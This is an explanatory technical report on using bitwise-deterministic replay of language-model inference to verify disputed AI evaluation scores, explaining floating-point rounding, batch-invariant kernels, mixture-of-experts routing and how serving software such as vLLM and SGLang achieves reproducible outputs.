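# Bitwise-deterministic replay of model inference as a check on disputed AI evaluation results

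## What would replaying a disputed evaluation show?

Bitwise-deterministic replay means re-running a recorded computation so that every stored number matches the original bit for bit. Checking a disputed AI evaluation (a test of what a model can do) this way means loading the same model, giving it the same questions under the same settings, and comparing the new answers with the recorded ones. Most of the work on making large language models reproducible in this way dates from September 2025 or later. Its developers wanted it for training models as well as for audits.

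Suppose an agreement requires extra safeguards before release for any model that solves at least 40% of a 1,000-item test of some dangerous capability. An inspectorate runs the test and reports that a model solved 410 items, ten more than the threshold. The model's owner claims that the inspectorate skewed the result, perhaps by altering the prompts or by running the test several times and reporting the run it preferred.

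In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from computer security: the "prover" makes a claim about a computation it ran, and the "verifier" checks that claim. Their prover is usually the company or state that develops the AI, and their verifier is a government body or third party. In the 41% dispute the roles are reversed. The inspectorate ran the test, so it is the prover, and the owner, or someone both sides accept, is the verifier. Baker and colleagues count verifying evaluation results among the things an agreement between states would need.

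### Why running the test again does not settle it

The obvious response is to run the same test on the same model again, with new random choices. A language model normally picks its words partly by chance, so the number of items it passes varies from run to run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass/fail score as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. Here that is √(0.41 × 0.59 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, which is already more than the one point in dispute.

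For this dispute 1.6 is an upper bound. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

where x is the model's chance of passing a given item and σ² is the variance of its result on that item when it tries again. The Var(x) part comes from the luck of which questions the testers drew, and two runs on the same 1,000 items share that luck, so it drops out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the remaining part prediction noise, and notes that it is the only noise to measure when the interest lies in one specific set of questions. How much remains depends on the items. If the model always solves the same 410 and never the other 590, there is no noise at all. If it has a 41% chance on every item, the full 1.6 points remain. Miller works through a case in between, with the chances spread evenly from zero to one; two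 thirds of the variance survives there, which would put the figure at about 1.3 points.

Measured noise is below the bound but still large enough to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their AI agents ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks. One agent averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, compared with the formula's maximum of 2.1. Its ten runs scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. The gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the twelve configurations.

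If the fresh run scores 39%, the two-point gap is unremarkable. Both runs are noisy, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of a single run, or up to 2.2 points. The owner could claim vindication and the inspectorate could attribute the gap to chance, and the results would be consistent with either explanation.

Even many fresh runs could leave a skew of a point or two in the disputed run undetected. Averaging a hundred of them would fix the model's typical pass rate to within about 0.16 points, and that might be the better approach if the only question were whether the model belongs above or below the line. But the accusation concerns one particular run, and repeating the test does not reduce the noise in that run. If the hundred runs averaged 39.5%, an honest single run would still score 41% or higher about one time in six, assuming the noise is at its upper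 bound.

### What happens during an evaluation run

An evaluation run starts with a test item, typically a question or task. A prompt template adds instructions and sometimes worked examples. Software then splits the text into tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes and generates.

The next step is inference, the model's own arithmetic. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how it runs in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A sampler then uses the logits to choose a token. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, it takes the highest-scoring token. Otherwise it draws one at random, favouring high scores, using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting number called the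 seed. In the second phase, decode, the model generates one token at a time, with another pass through its weights for each. The server keeps intermediate results for the tokens already processed in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing the whole text at every step. Generation stops when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit.

The sampler is the only deliberately random part of model inference. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that with a fixed seed, the sampler always turns the same logits into the same token. If two runs share a seed but produce different tokens, the logits must have differed.

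A server usually groups requests into a batch and processes them together. Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* explains that at every generation step, the scheduler removes finished requests and fills their places from the queue, so a test item may be processed alongside dozens of other requests before its answer is complete. The arithmetic runs in kernels, small GPU programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Serving software often has several kernels for the same operation and picks among them partly by the size of the batch. It may also skip repeated work. When many prompts open with the same text, as test prompts tend to, vLLM by default reuses the stored results for that opening. All of these details matter when trying to reproduce an output bit for bit.

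Some tests also give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Bjarnason and colleagues describe such a run as a growing transcript in which the model writes a response, the environment returns a result, and both are added to what the model reads next. One changed token near the start can therefore lead to a different command, a different result and eventually a different solution. In their experiments, runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of tokens.

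Finally, the grader finds the answer in the model's text and marks it, and the score is the share of items that pass. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, took one fixed set of answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored it with three different rules for locating the final answer. The scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Another of Verma's experiments changed only the length limit. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens per answer, because almost every answer broke off before reaching a number, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. An owner who suspects that a score is skewed by one point therefore has many possible causes to check besides the model's weights.

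### How a replay differs from a fresh run

A replay holds all of this fixed. The verifier, or a machine that both sides trust, loads the same weights, prompts, settings and seeds, runs the test again, and compares the new output with the recorded output token by token. If the logits were also recorded, the verifier can compare those too, since two runs may choose the same tokens from slightly different scores. The replay repeats the original random choices, so a dispute about the output can be settled by checking whether the two outputs are identical, with no sampling noise to argue about and no error bar to compute. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a commercial system for verifiable inference, treats inference as a function that produces exactly one output for a given model, hardware, prompt, seed and set of decoding settings.

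Two checks that take less compute are worth trying before a replay. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) distinguishes three steps: checking that stored outputs match their published fingerprints and that the totals add up, re-grading those outputs with the published scoring code, and generating the outputs again. The first two need no model and can run offline. In the 41% dispute, they would expose a miscount or a reported score that the agreed grading code does not reproduce. They cannot show that the 1,000 answers on file came from the model, which requires running it.

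Such a replay can end in three ways. In a match, every token of all 1,000 answers agrees with the record, so the same grader must give 410 again. In a mismatch, at least one token differs. The comparison then shows the item and position where the two runs first differ, and re-grading shows how much the score changes, if at all. Forty answers could be worded differently and the total could still be 410. The replay may also be impossible, perhaps because nobody recorded a seed or a software version, a web page that the model consulted has since changed, or the owner refuses to put the weights on a machine the inspectorate can access. What a match proves depends on which manipulations the replay would have exposed. The other two results are even harder to interpret, because an honest prover can produce either of them.

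### Honest runs usually differ too

On an ordinary server, an honest replay should be expected to produce a mismatch, even with randomness switched off. The best-known demonstration is in Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. Given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding, a large open Qwen model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

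The effect can change test results as well as wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) again used greedy decoding and varied only how busy the server was. The model's answer changed on 33 of the same 1,319 mathematics problems that Verma used. At that rate, about 25 answers would change in a 1,000-item test, against a margin of ten. Not every change would alter a grade, and changes in opposite directions would partly cancel, but the total could easily move by a few items without anyone changing the model or the test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that one unchanged prompt scored 62.3%, 63.7% and 63.3% in three passes over a set of such mathematics problems. Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread between runs and sometimes increased it, though the tools and environment in their tests may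 have contributed.

This happens because computers round as they add, and the order of the additions depends on what else the server is doing. Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function whose inputs include the prompt, the seed, the model, the deployment (the serving software, the GPUs and so on) and the state of the batch, meaning the other requests in progress and whatever is in the cache. *EigenAI*'s function leaves out the state of the batch. The person who sends a prompt doesn't choose or see that state.

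Ordinary equipment can still repeat a run exactly. For *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), researchers sent requests to a server one at a time, with greedy decoding and with the reuse of cached results switched off. The workload was eighty multi-turn episodes in which the model called tools, with about ten requests per episode. In all ten configurations tested, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. When the researchers switched reuse back on, the outputs diverged because they also depended on what the server had cached, which was not part of the request.

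That result came from small models on a single consumer graphics card, handling one request at a time, which would be slow for a large test. Still, it suggests that the obstacle is an uncontrolled input more than any randomness in the hardware. A replay also requires more of the inspectorate than a fresh run would. If the batch influenced the original answers, the replay has to reproduce the batch too, and Baker and colleagues propose replaying whole batches for models that route each input according to the other inputs in its batch. The alternative is to run the original test on software that keeps the batch from affecting the answer. Either way, the inspectorate has to make the arrangements before the test begins, without knowing whether anyone will dispute the result.

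## Why does the same model answer the same prompt differently?

Two greedy runs of the same prompt can give different outputs when the GPU adds the same numbers in a different order, because rounding then produces different logits.

### How the order of addition changes a sum

Language models do their arithmetic in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Many use a 16-bit format called bf16. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) gives its layout as 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1; the remaining bit is the sign. Seven bits leave wide gaps between neighbouring numbers. For example, between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even integers.

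Take the sum of 256, 1 and 1, storing every intermediate total in bf16:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Adding 1 to 256 should give 257, which bf16 cannot represent. 257 is exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is zero, here 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again for the same reason. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258, which bf16 can represent.

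Unlike addition in mathematics, floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the numbers differently can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Shuffling them 10,000 times and adding them in each order produced 102 different totals.

Real GPUs lose less precision than the bf16 example suggests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication kernels keep their running totals in fp32, a 32-bit format with 23 mantissa bits, and convert to bf16 only when they store the result. In fp32, both orders above give 258. Longer sums still pick up errors, but these are much smaller, and rounding to bf16 usually removes them. Occasionally, two orders give totals on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. One might give 256.9999 and the other 257.0001,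 which would be stored as 256 and 258.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how much of this reaches the logits. They ran texts through a small Qwen model, first one at a time and then in batches of 32, and tracked the gap between the two highest logits, because that gap decides a greedy choice. In both 16-bit formats, about half of the gaps did not change at all. The smallest change among the rest was one step of the format's own scale:

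| Format | Mantissa bits | Spacing of numbers just above 256 | Smallest change in the logit gap | Top tokens changed, of 32,640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 7 | 2 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| fp32 | 23 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 | 0 |

The step shrinks by a factor of 8 from bf16 to fp16, which has three more mantissa bits, and by a factor of 8,192 from fp16 to fp32, which has thirteen more. These are the factors expected from rounding (2³ and 2¹³). In other models, Khatri found that changing the batch size disturbed internal values about eight times as much in bf16 as in fp16.

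### Why a busy server adds in a different order

Before September 2025, the usual explanation for this was that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, so the numbers they produce are added in an unpredictable order too. Some kernels do behave this way because they use atomic additions, in which many cores add to one shared total, each as soon as it is ready. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is added, but not the order.

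Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that the forward pass, the single trip through a model's layers that produces the next logits, typically contains no atomic additions. Kernels can avoid them with little loss of performance. There are usually enough separate results that each core can compute its own from start to finish. When several cores must share one sum, each adds up its own part, and the kernel then combines the parts in a fixed order. They multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was bitwise identical. If thread timing affected this operation, some results should have differed.

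The post's next test changes the batch size. It multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, then repeats the multiplication with that row as the first of 2,048. The first row's result changes, even though mathematically it doesn't depend on the other rows. Rerunning either version reproduces its result bit for bit. The lab calls a kernel batch-invariant if a row's result stays the same at every batch size, and most fast kernels are not batch-invariant.

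The cause is how kernels divide work among the chip's cores. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 132 cores called streaming multiprocessors. A matrix-multiplication kernel cuts its output into tiles and gives each core a tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, makes only 64 tiles, which would leave more than half of the cores idle. To use the idle cores, the kernel can divide each long sum among several cores and then add the partial totals, a method called split-K. Dividing a sum changes how the additions are grouped, which changes the rounding. In decode, each request contributes one row to the matrix, so the number of requests in the batch influences whether the kernel splits the sums and into how many parts.

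In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) print kernel code that shows this dependence on batch size. The kernel handles attention, the operation in which a model consults the earlier text held in the KV cache. The code divides a target of 528 by 8 times the batch size, rounds up, and caps the answer at 64. With long texts, the kernel splits the sum into 64 pieces for a request running alone and into 3 for a request in a batch of 32. Bao and colleagues examined kernels written by AI agents. Batching was relevant to 83 of them, and 19 of those produced different bits for the same input in different batches.

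Standard libraries can also return different results for the same row when the batch size changes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a test of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, at twelve batch sizes between 1 and 64. At eleven of them, the first row's result differed from the result when that row was computed alone, for every matrix shape and GPU tested. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, also states that cuBLAS cannot provide batch invariance, which is one reason the lab wrote its own kernels.

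Xin and colleagues list other ways the batch can affect a request's arithmetic. When several GPUs share the work of each layer (tensor parallelism), they have to add their partial sums together, and the software chooses how to do this based on how many bytes the batch is sending. The boundary between prefill and decode also matters, because the arithmetic for a 150-token text is grouped differently if the model processes it all at once than if it processes 100 tokens and then generates 50. Reusing cached text can shift that boundary.

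This matters because server batch sizes change with traffic. That is how Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different texts when it ran its Feynman prompt 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B. The most common text appeared only 78 times. When the researchers swapped in kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

That swap is the best evidence for the lab's account because it altered the suspected cause and the variation disappeared. According to the post, results depend on load in the same way when servers run on CPUs or Google's TPU chips instead of GPUs.

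### What repeats exactly, and what does not

People use "nondeterministic" for two different situations. In the first, a computation may give varying results even when every condition is the same, so nobody can count on reproducing them. In the second, it gives the same result under the same conditions, but the result depends on a condition the user cannot see, such as the batch size. An exact replay is then possible, provided that somebody recorded the hidden condition.

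Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested which of these describes ordinary inference software. Cankaya ran unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library on rented NVIDIA GPUs, with all special determinism settings off. Most prompts were around 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens) and, in Transformers, some of the model's internal values. When comparing decode under different conditions, Cankaya fed the same tokens to both runs so that one differing token could not change the rest of the output.

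The difference between runs was exactly zero when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size were all fixed. It was also zero between separate A100 cards at two cloud providers, one of which used a different version of the card's connector, so manufacturing differences between individual chips did not affect the results.

The exception involved quantized models, which store their weights as small integers to save memory and convert them back during the computation. The tests covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, and some of the integer-quantized ones gave different results on repeated runs. Cankaya narrowed down the cause with Qwen3-8B. A version quantized in the GPTQ format gave identical results on repeated runs when vLLM used its Marlin kernel. With Marlin switched off, vLLM fell back on the ExLlama kernel,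 and the results diverged. ExLlama's source code contains atomic additions, so the older explanation holds for a few kernels, and anyone planning a replay needs to check for them. Because the fault is in the kernel rather than the model, switching kernels can remove it.

Results from other experiments are mostly consistent with this. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty processed every text twice on its own before trying it in a batch, and none of the model's top choices changed between the two solo runs. Verma's result is a partial exception. When he repeated a set of mathematics prompts with the same settings and attention kernel, 0.86% of the outputs still differed. He did not trace the cause, and his description does not establish that the server formed identical batches each time.

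In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other requests in a batch sometimes affected the first request's output, but their content never did. Moving from a batch of 4 to a batch of 5 sometimes left every bit unchanged, because the software chose the same order of addition for both. Cankaya calls such groups of batch sizes "equivalence classes". In decode, they became rarer as the text grew longer. In prefill, they became more common, and above roughly 4,000 tokens the batch size stopped making any difference. Every token of every prompt adds a row to the matrix in prefill, so long prompts fill the GPU by themselves and the choice of kernel no longer changes with batch size.

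Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw similar groupings in a different model on a different GPU. With texts of 512 tokens, batches of 8, 16 and 32 all gave the same logit gaps as a text running alone. With 384 tokens, only the batch of 32 did, and batches of 8 and 16 changed more than half of the gaps. A laboratory that tested its server only at 512 tokens would therefore find no problem. The pattern depends on the combination of library, chip and model, so it is a poor basis for planning a replay. However, it shows that a replay can match exactly even when it used the wrong batch size.

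### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Most rounding differences don't change the text, because the choice of token can change only when the top two are nearly tied. If the top token's logit leads by 3 points, a disturbance of 0.06 has no effect. In an fp16 run covering 32,640 positions, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 62 changed choices. All of them occurred where the gap was below 0.05, and only 4.3% of positions had a gap that small. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares number formats instead of batch sizes and reaches a similar conclusion. Prompts whose texts diverged had internal errors about as large as prompts whose texts agreed, but their top two tokens were closer in score.

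Near-ties are uncommon at any one token, but an answer contains many tokens. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often a change of batch altered the next token while the two texts still agreed. Across five models and three sets of test problems, the rate was between 0.3% and 1.3% per token. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics it was 0.48%. If p is the rate and each token is an independent draw, the chance that n tokens pass without a change is

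(1 − p)ⁿ

At a rate of 0.48% per token, the chance that the whole answer matches is 62% for 100 tokens and about 9% for 512. The independence assumption is crude, but it explains why short answers often match and long chains of reasoning seldom do. Khatri found the same build-up over just 20 tokens. Changing only the batch size in bf16 altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token 25% of the pairs differed. In fp32, none of the pairs diverged.

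In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer 350 requests from a collection of real chat conversations, each processed alone, generating 512 tokens per answer. They then sent the same requests to the server at six per second, so that it processed them in shifting batches. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. But after the first difference, most had close to zero matching tokens before the second.

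Rounding causes the first differing token, but most later differences arise because the model is then continuing from a different text. Counting differing tokens also exaggerates how different the answers are, because it compares them position by position. If one answer inserts an extra word and then continues as before, nearly every later position counts as a mismatch. The number of differing tokens is therefore a poor measure of the size of the original rounding difference.

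Chu and colleagues found that rounding errors do not accumulate token by token until the text changes. They compared the KV cache with that of a reference run and aligned the results at the first changed token. The deviation stayed flat before that token, then jumped at it by a factor of 41 for one half of the cache and 44 for the other in Llama-3.1-8B.

Researchers agree less about what happens inside a single forward pass. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) describes an "avalanche effect" in a model's early layers, where a tiny disturbance either grows rapidly or dies out. Khatri found almost no growth from layer to layer, with a median factor of 1.01. The two findings may be compatible, because Khatri's first measurement came after the third layer, and an avalanche could be over by then.

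### Why mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive

Most of the largest current models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. A dense model, by contrast, uses all of its weights for every token. Routing makes the output depend on the batch in two further ways.

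In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens at a time. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that tokens from different requests then share this limited capacity. If the expert first selected for a token is full, the token may go to another expert or to none. The output is therefore deterministic for the whole batch, but not for any single request in it. A contributor to *Why the API output is inconsistent*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, cited the paper and named this effect as one of the two most likely reasons that GPT-4's output varied at temperature zero. The other was the unpredictable order of addition on GPUs.

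This kind of dependence would persist even in exact arithmetic, so fixing the order of addition would not remove it. Xin and colleagues state that their method assumes each request's output is mathematically a function of its own input, which would not hold for a model with competing tokens. Baker and colleagues propose replaying whole batches for this case, since knowing the size of each batch would not be enough. Not every mixture-of-experts model works this way in practice. Cankaya tested several and found that the content of neighbouring requests never mattered, which suggests that tokens were not competing for places in those setups.

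Rounding can also change the routing in a mixture-of-experts model. If two experts are nearly tied for the last available slot, a difference in the final bits of their scores can decide which one processes the token. A small rounding difference can therefore bring in a different set of weights partway through the computation. A dense model has no routing step inside its layers, so a small difference there stays small until the model chooses a token.

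*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such switches are in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one program, fed the same tokens through another, and compared the routing. About 10% of the router decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The gap between the two programs' token probabilities, measured as KL divergence, was about 2.4 times as large as for a dense Qwen model. Forcing the second program to use the first one's routing halved the gap, bringing it almost to the dense model's level, so routing seems to account for most of the extra sensitivity.

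Those figures compare an inference program with a training program, and the two differ in much more than batch size. There is less evidence on the effect of batches alone. Verma ran one prompt in five batch arrangements and repeated this five times per model. One dense model produced a single text and another produced two distinct texts. Qwen3-30B-A3B also produced two, and gpt-oss-20b, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, averaged 3.8. The models also differed in size and design, and Verma did not record which experts they used, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of routing. Qwen3-235B, which produced the 80 Feynman texts, is also a mixture of experts, and a dense model might have produced fewer.

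## How do batch-invariant kernels make answers repeat?

Batch-invariant kernels add up the numbers behind each result in the same order, however many other requests the server is processing. Bao and colleagues state the requirement formally. In slightly simplified notation, a kernel K is batch-invariant if

K(B)ᵢ = K(B′)ⱼ

for any two batches B and B′ that contain the same request, at position i in one and position j in the other. The equals sign means equality in every bit. The batches may differ in size, in the other requests they contain, and in where the request sits.

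Many of a model's operations already meet this requirement because they handle each number separately. Thinking Machines Lab therefore had to rewrite only the operations that sum many numbers: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

### RMSNorm

Inside the model, a long row of numbers represents each token. RMSNorm rescales that row so that its typical size stays near one:

yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

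Here x is the row, w is a set of learned weights and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Computing the mean requires summing over the whole row, which may have thousands of entries.

A kernel normally gives each row to one GPU core, which computes the entire sum. Larger batches don't change the order of addition, since each core takes several rows in turn. In a small batch of, say, 4 rows, most cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each row's sum across several cores, which does change the order. Split-K does this in matrix multiplication.

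The simplest fix is never to divide a row. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway. A kernel could also divide every row in the same way at all batch sizes. vLLM's published code takes the first approach. One group of threads processes each row, 1,024 numbers at a time, so the order of operations depends only on the row's length.

### Matrix multiplication

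Like split-K, the choice of hardware instruction can make a matrix multiplication's result depend on the batch size. GPUs multiply matrices on special units called tensor cores, which process a small block of numbers per instruction. Instructions for different block sizes may add the numbers in a block in different orders. A kernel that switches to a smaller block for a small batch can therefore change the rounding even if it never splits a sum. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

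Thinking Machines Lab compiled one kernel configuration, without split-K, and used it for every batch size. In vLLM's code, for example, such a configuration for bf16 cuts the output into tiles of 128 by 128 numbers and adds 64 terms of each sum at a time. If a layer is 4,096 numbers wide, each output is a sum of 4,096 products, which the kernel always adds in 64 steps, from first to last, into one fp32 running total. A request in decode supplies one row. If it is alone, the kernel still processes a tile 128 rows high and discards the other 127 rows, which wastes work but keeps the order of addition the same.

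On the H100 generation of GPUs, the same code keeps NVIDIA's library and uses a memory setting to stop it from splitting sums, a technique called split-K. According to a comment in the code, split-K is the only source of batch dependence on those chips. vLLM's developers have since relaxed the single configuration. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its current documentation, tile settings on some GPUs now depend on the batch size. This can be compatible with batch invariance, because a tile's height and width determine which outputs a core computes, and each output's terms can still be added in the same order. Xin and colleagues likewise point out that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, and that batch dependence comes from switching between them.

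### Attention

Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because its sums get longer as the text does. For each new token, the model computes a weighted average over all the earlier tokens, using the keys and values stored in the KV cache. If the server divides the text differently, the order of addition can change, even if the number of requests stays the same.

In decode, fast kernels keep the cores busy with a method called split-KV, which divides the cached text into pieces, processes them on different cores and combines the results. It usually divides the text evenly into as many pieces as it takes to fill the GPU.

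To see how this changes the answer, suppose a GPU has four cores and a request has eight tokens. The first token contributes 256 to one number in the output, and the other seven contribute 1 each. Suppose also that the kernel stores every total in bf16, as in the earlier sum of 256, 1 and 1, so that the rounding is visible.

If the request is alone, the kernel makes four pieces of two tokens, one per core:

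(256 + 1) + (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 262

If there are two requests, each gets two cores, so the kernel makes two pieces of four tokens:

(256 + 1 + 1 + 1) + (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 256 + 4 = 260

In the second case, the first piece stays at 256 because each added 1 rounds away.

The fix is to choose the size of the pieces in advance and let their number vary. With two-token pieces, a request processed alone still has four pieces. Two requests together have eight, so each core processes two in turn. The first request's total is 262 both times. The exact sum is 263, so a batch-invariant kernel still makes rounding errors, but it makes the same ones every time.

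Thinking Machines Lab gives a more realistic case with 1,000 cached tokens. A kernel that splits them into four pieces would normally make each piece 250 tokens long. With a fixed size of 256, the pieces are 256, 256, 256 and 232 tokens long at any batch size.

Fixing the number of pieces at four would keep batch size from affecting the result, but the result could still depend on how many tokens the server processes together. In a 1,000-token text, the calculation for the 500th token uses the first 500 tokens. If the server handles the whole text in one pass, the boundaries fall every 250 tokens, and those 500 tokens fill two pieces. If the server generates the 500th token by itself, the same 500 tokens make four pieces of 125. With a fixed piece size of 256, they form pieces of 256 and 244 in both cases.

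The boundary between cached and new text causes a similar problem. Suppose the cache holds 80 tokens, 48 new ones arrive, and the kernel works in blocks of 32. If it processes the two groups separately, it needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it processes all 128 together, it needs four. The lab solves this by writing the new tokens' keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so that the kernel always reads one continuous sequence.

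These three rewrites are what made all 1,000 of the lab's Feynman completions identical, across their full length of 1,000 tokens.

### How serving software adopted the method

SGLang, another widely used open-source serving program, added a deterministic mode less than two weeks after the lab's post. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes three tests that SGLang's developers ran on Qwen3-8B, a dense model. In the "single" test, they sent the same prompt in batches of different sizes. In the "mixed" test, they put short and long prompts in the same batch. In the "prefix" test, they cut prompts of several lengths from one long text and batched them at random. They ran 50 trials of each test with three different attention kernels.

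In normal mode, a prompt usually produced several different outputs. With a prefix of 2,048 tokens, the 50 trials produced 18 different outputs, the most of any case. In deterministic mode, every prompt produced exactly one output with every attention kernel.

The developers also had to change how SGLang divides long prompts. Servers often process a long prompt in chunks, a technique called chunked prefill, so that it doesn't hold up other requests. The post's example has two prompts of 6,000 tokens, a maximum chunk of 8,192 tokens and attention pieces of 2,048 tokens. By default, SGLang fills the first chunk with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. That cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second piece, and the position of the cut depends on the length of the first prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang ends the chunk after the second prompt's first piece and leaves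 the whole second piece for the next chunk.

In these tests, reuse of cached prefixes was off for two of the three attention kernels, Triton and FlashInfer. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, lists reuse as supported for Triton but still not for FlashInfer. It also includes a mixture-of-experts example, whereas the first release supported only dense models.

vLLM has a similar mode, which users switch on with a single setting. vLLM still describes it as a beta feature, but its developers have tested it on a long list of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The documentation states that outputs will not depend on the size of the batch or the order of requests in it. It makes no such statement about chunked prompts or reused prefixes. vLLM's *[Feature]: Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), the project's list of remaining work,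 puts support for prefix caching under "nice to have".

The same kernels can also make two different programs produce identical results. For vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, engineers checked every kernel call in the forward pass of a small Qwen model and used vLLM's batch-invariant operations in TorchTitan, a separate training program. The two programs then computed bitwise-identical probabilities for the same tokens. The engineers warned that this would be fragile to maintain, because each program had its own copy of the model's code and a slight change to either could break the match.

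### DeepSeek-V4's kernels

DeepSeek designed batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models so that training and inference would produce the same bits. It avoided split-KV for attention. If one core processes each sequence from beginning to end, the order of addition cannot depend on the batch.

That leaves cores idle in a different way. Suppose a GPU has 132 cores and 140 sequences of equal length. The first 132 sequences run at once, and the remaining 8 then take just as long while 124 cores wait. Engineers call each round a "wave" and call the resulting waste "wave quantization".

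*DeepSeek-V4* describes a solution that uses two kernels. The first handles full waves, with one core per sequence. The second handles the final, partly filled wave and assigns several cores to each sequence, which exchange data through a fast shared memory. The engineers designed the second kernel to add numbers in the same order as the first. Batch size can therefore determine which kernel processes a request without changing the bits of the result.

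For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's cuBLAS library with its own DeepGEMM and, in most cases, stopped using split-K, which divides each sum among several cores. One exception is a matrix multiplication with only 24 outputs per token, in a component that mixes several parallel copies of the model's internal state between layers. With tiles of 128 by 128, a batch of up to 128 tokens would fit into one tile and use only one core. For small batches, DeepSeek therefore still divides these sums, but each core stores its partial sum separately and a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order. This removes the variation that atomic additions would cause. For the result to be batch-invariant, the number of parts must also stay the same when the batch size changes.

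Batch-invariant kernels take skill to write, and a later rewrite can break their batch invariance. Bao and colleagues tried to automate some of the work by adding two checks to AI agents that write kernels. One check searches the source code for settings that depend on the batch, such as the number of splits. The other runs the same input in several batches and compares the outputs bit by bit. With these checks, the share of generated kernels that passed the researchers' batch-invariance tests rose from 67.6% to 91.9%.

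### A definition for the whole system

A server may not repeat its answers even if all its kernels are batch-invariant. The program that calls the kernels, usually called the engine, decides how to divide prompts, which requests to run together, and when to reuse, discard or recompute cached text. If these decisions change the inputs to a kernel, its outputs may change too.

In September 2026, Qin, Du and colleagues proposed a definition in *Vosti* that covers the engine as well as the kernels. It fixes a configuration W, which includes the model's weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. Each time the engine produces a token for a request, it emits a record (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the exact bits of all the logits and y is the chosen token. For a request r in an execution T of the engine, viewᵣ(T) lists only r's records, in order.

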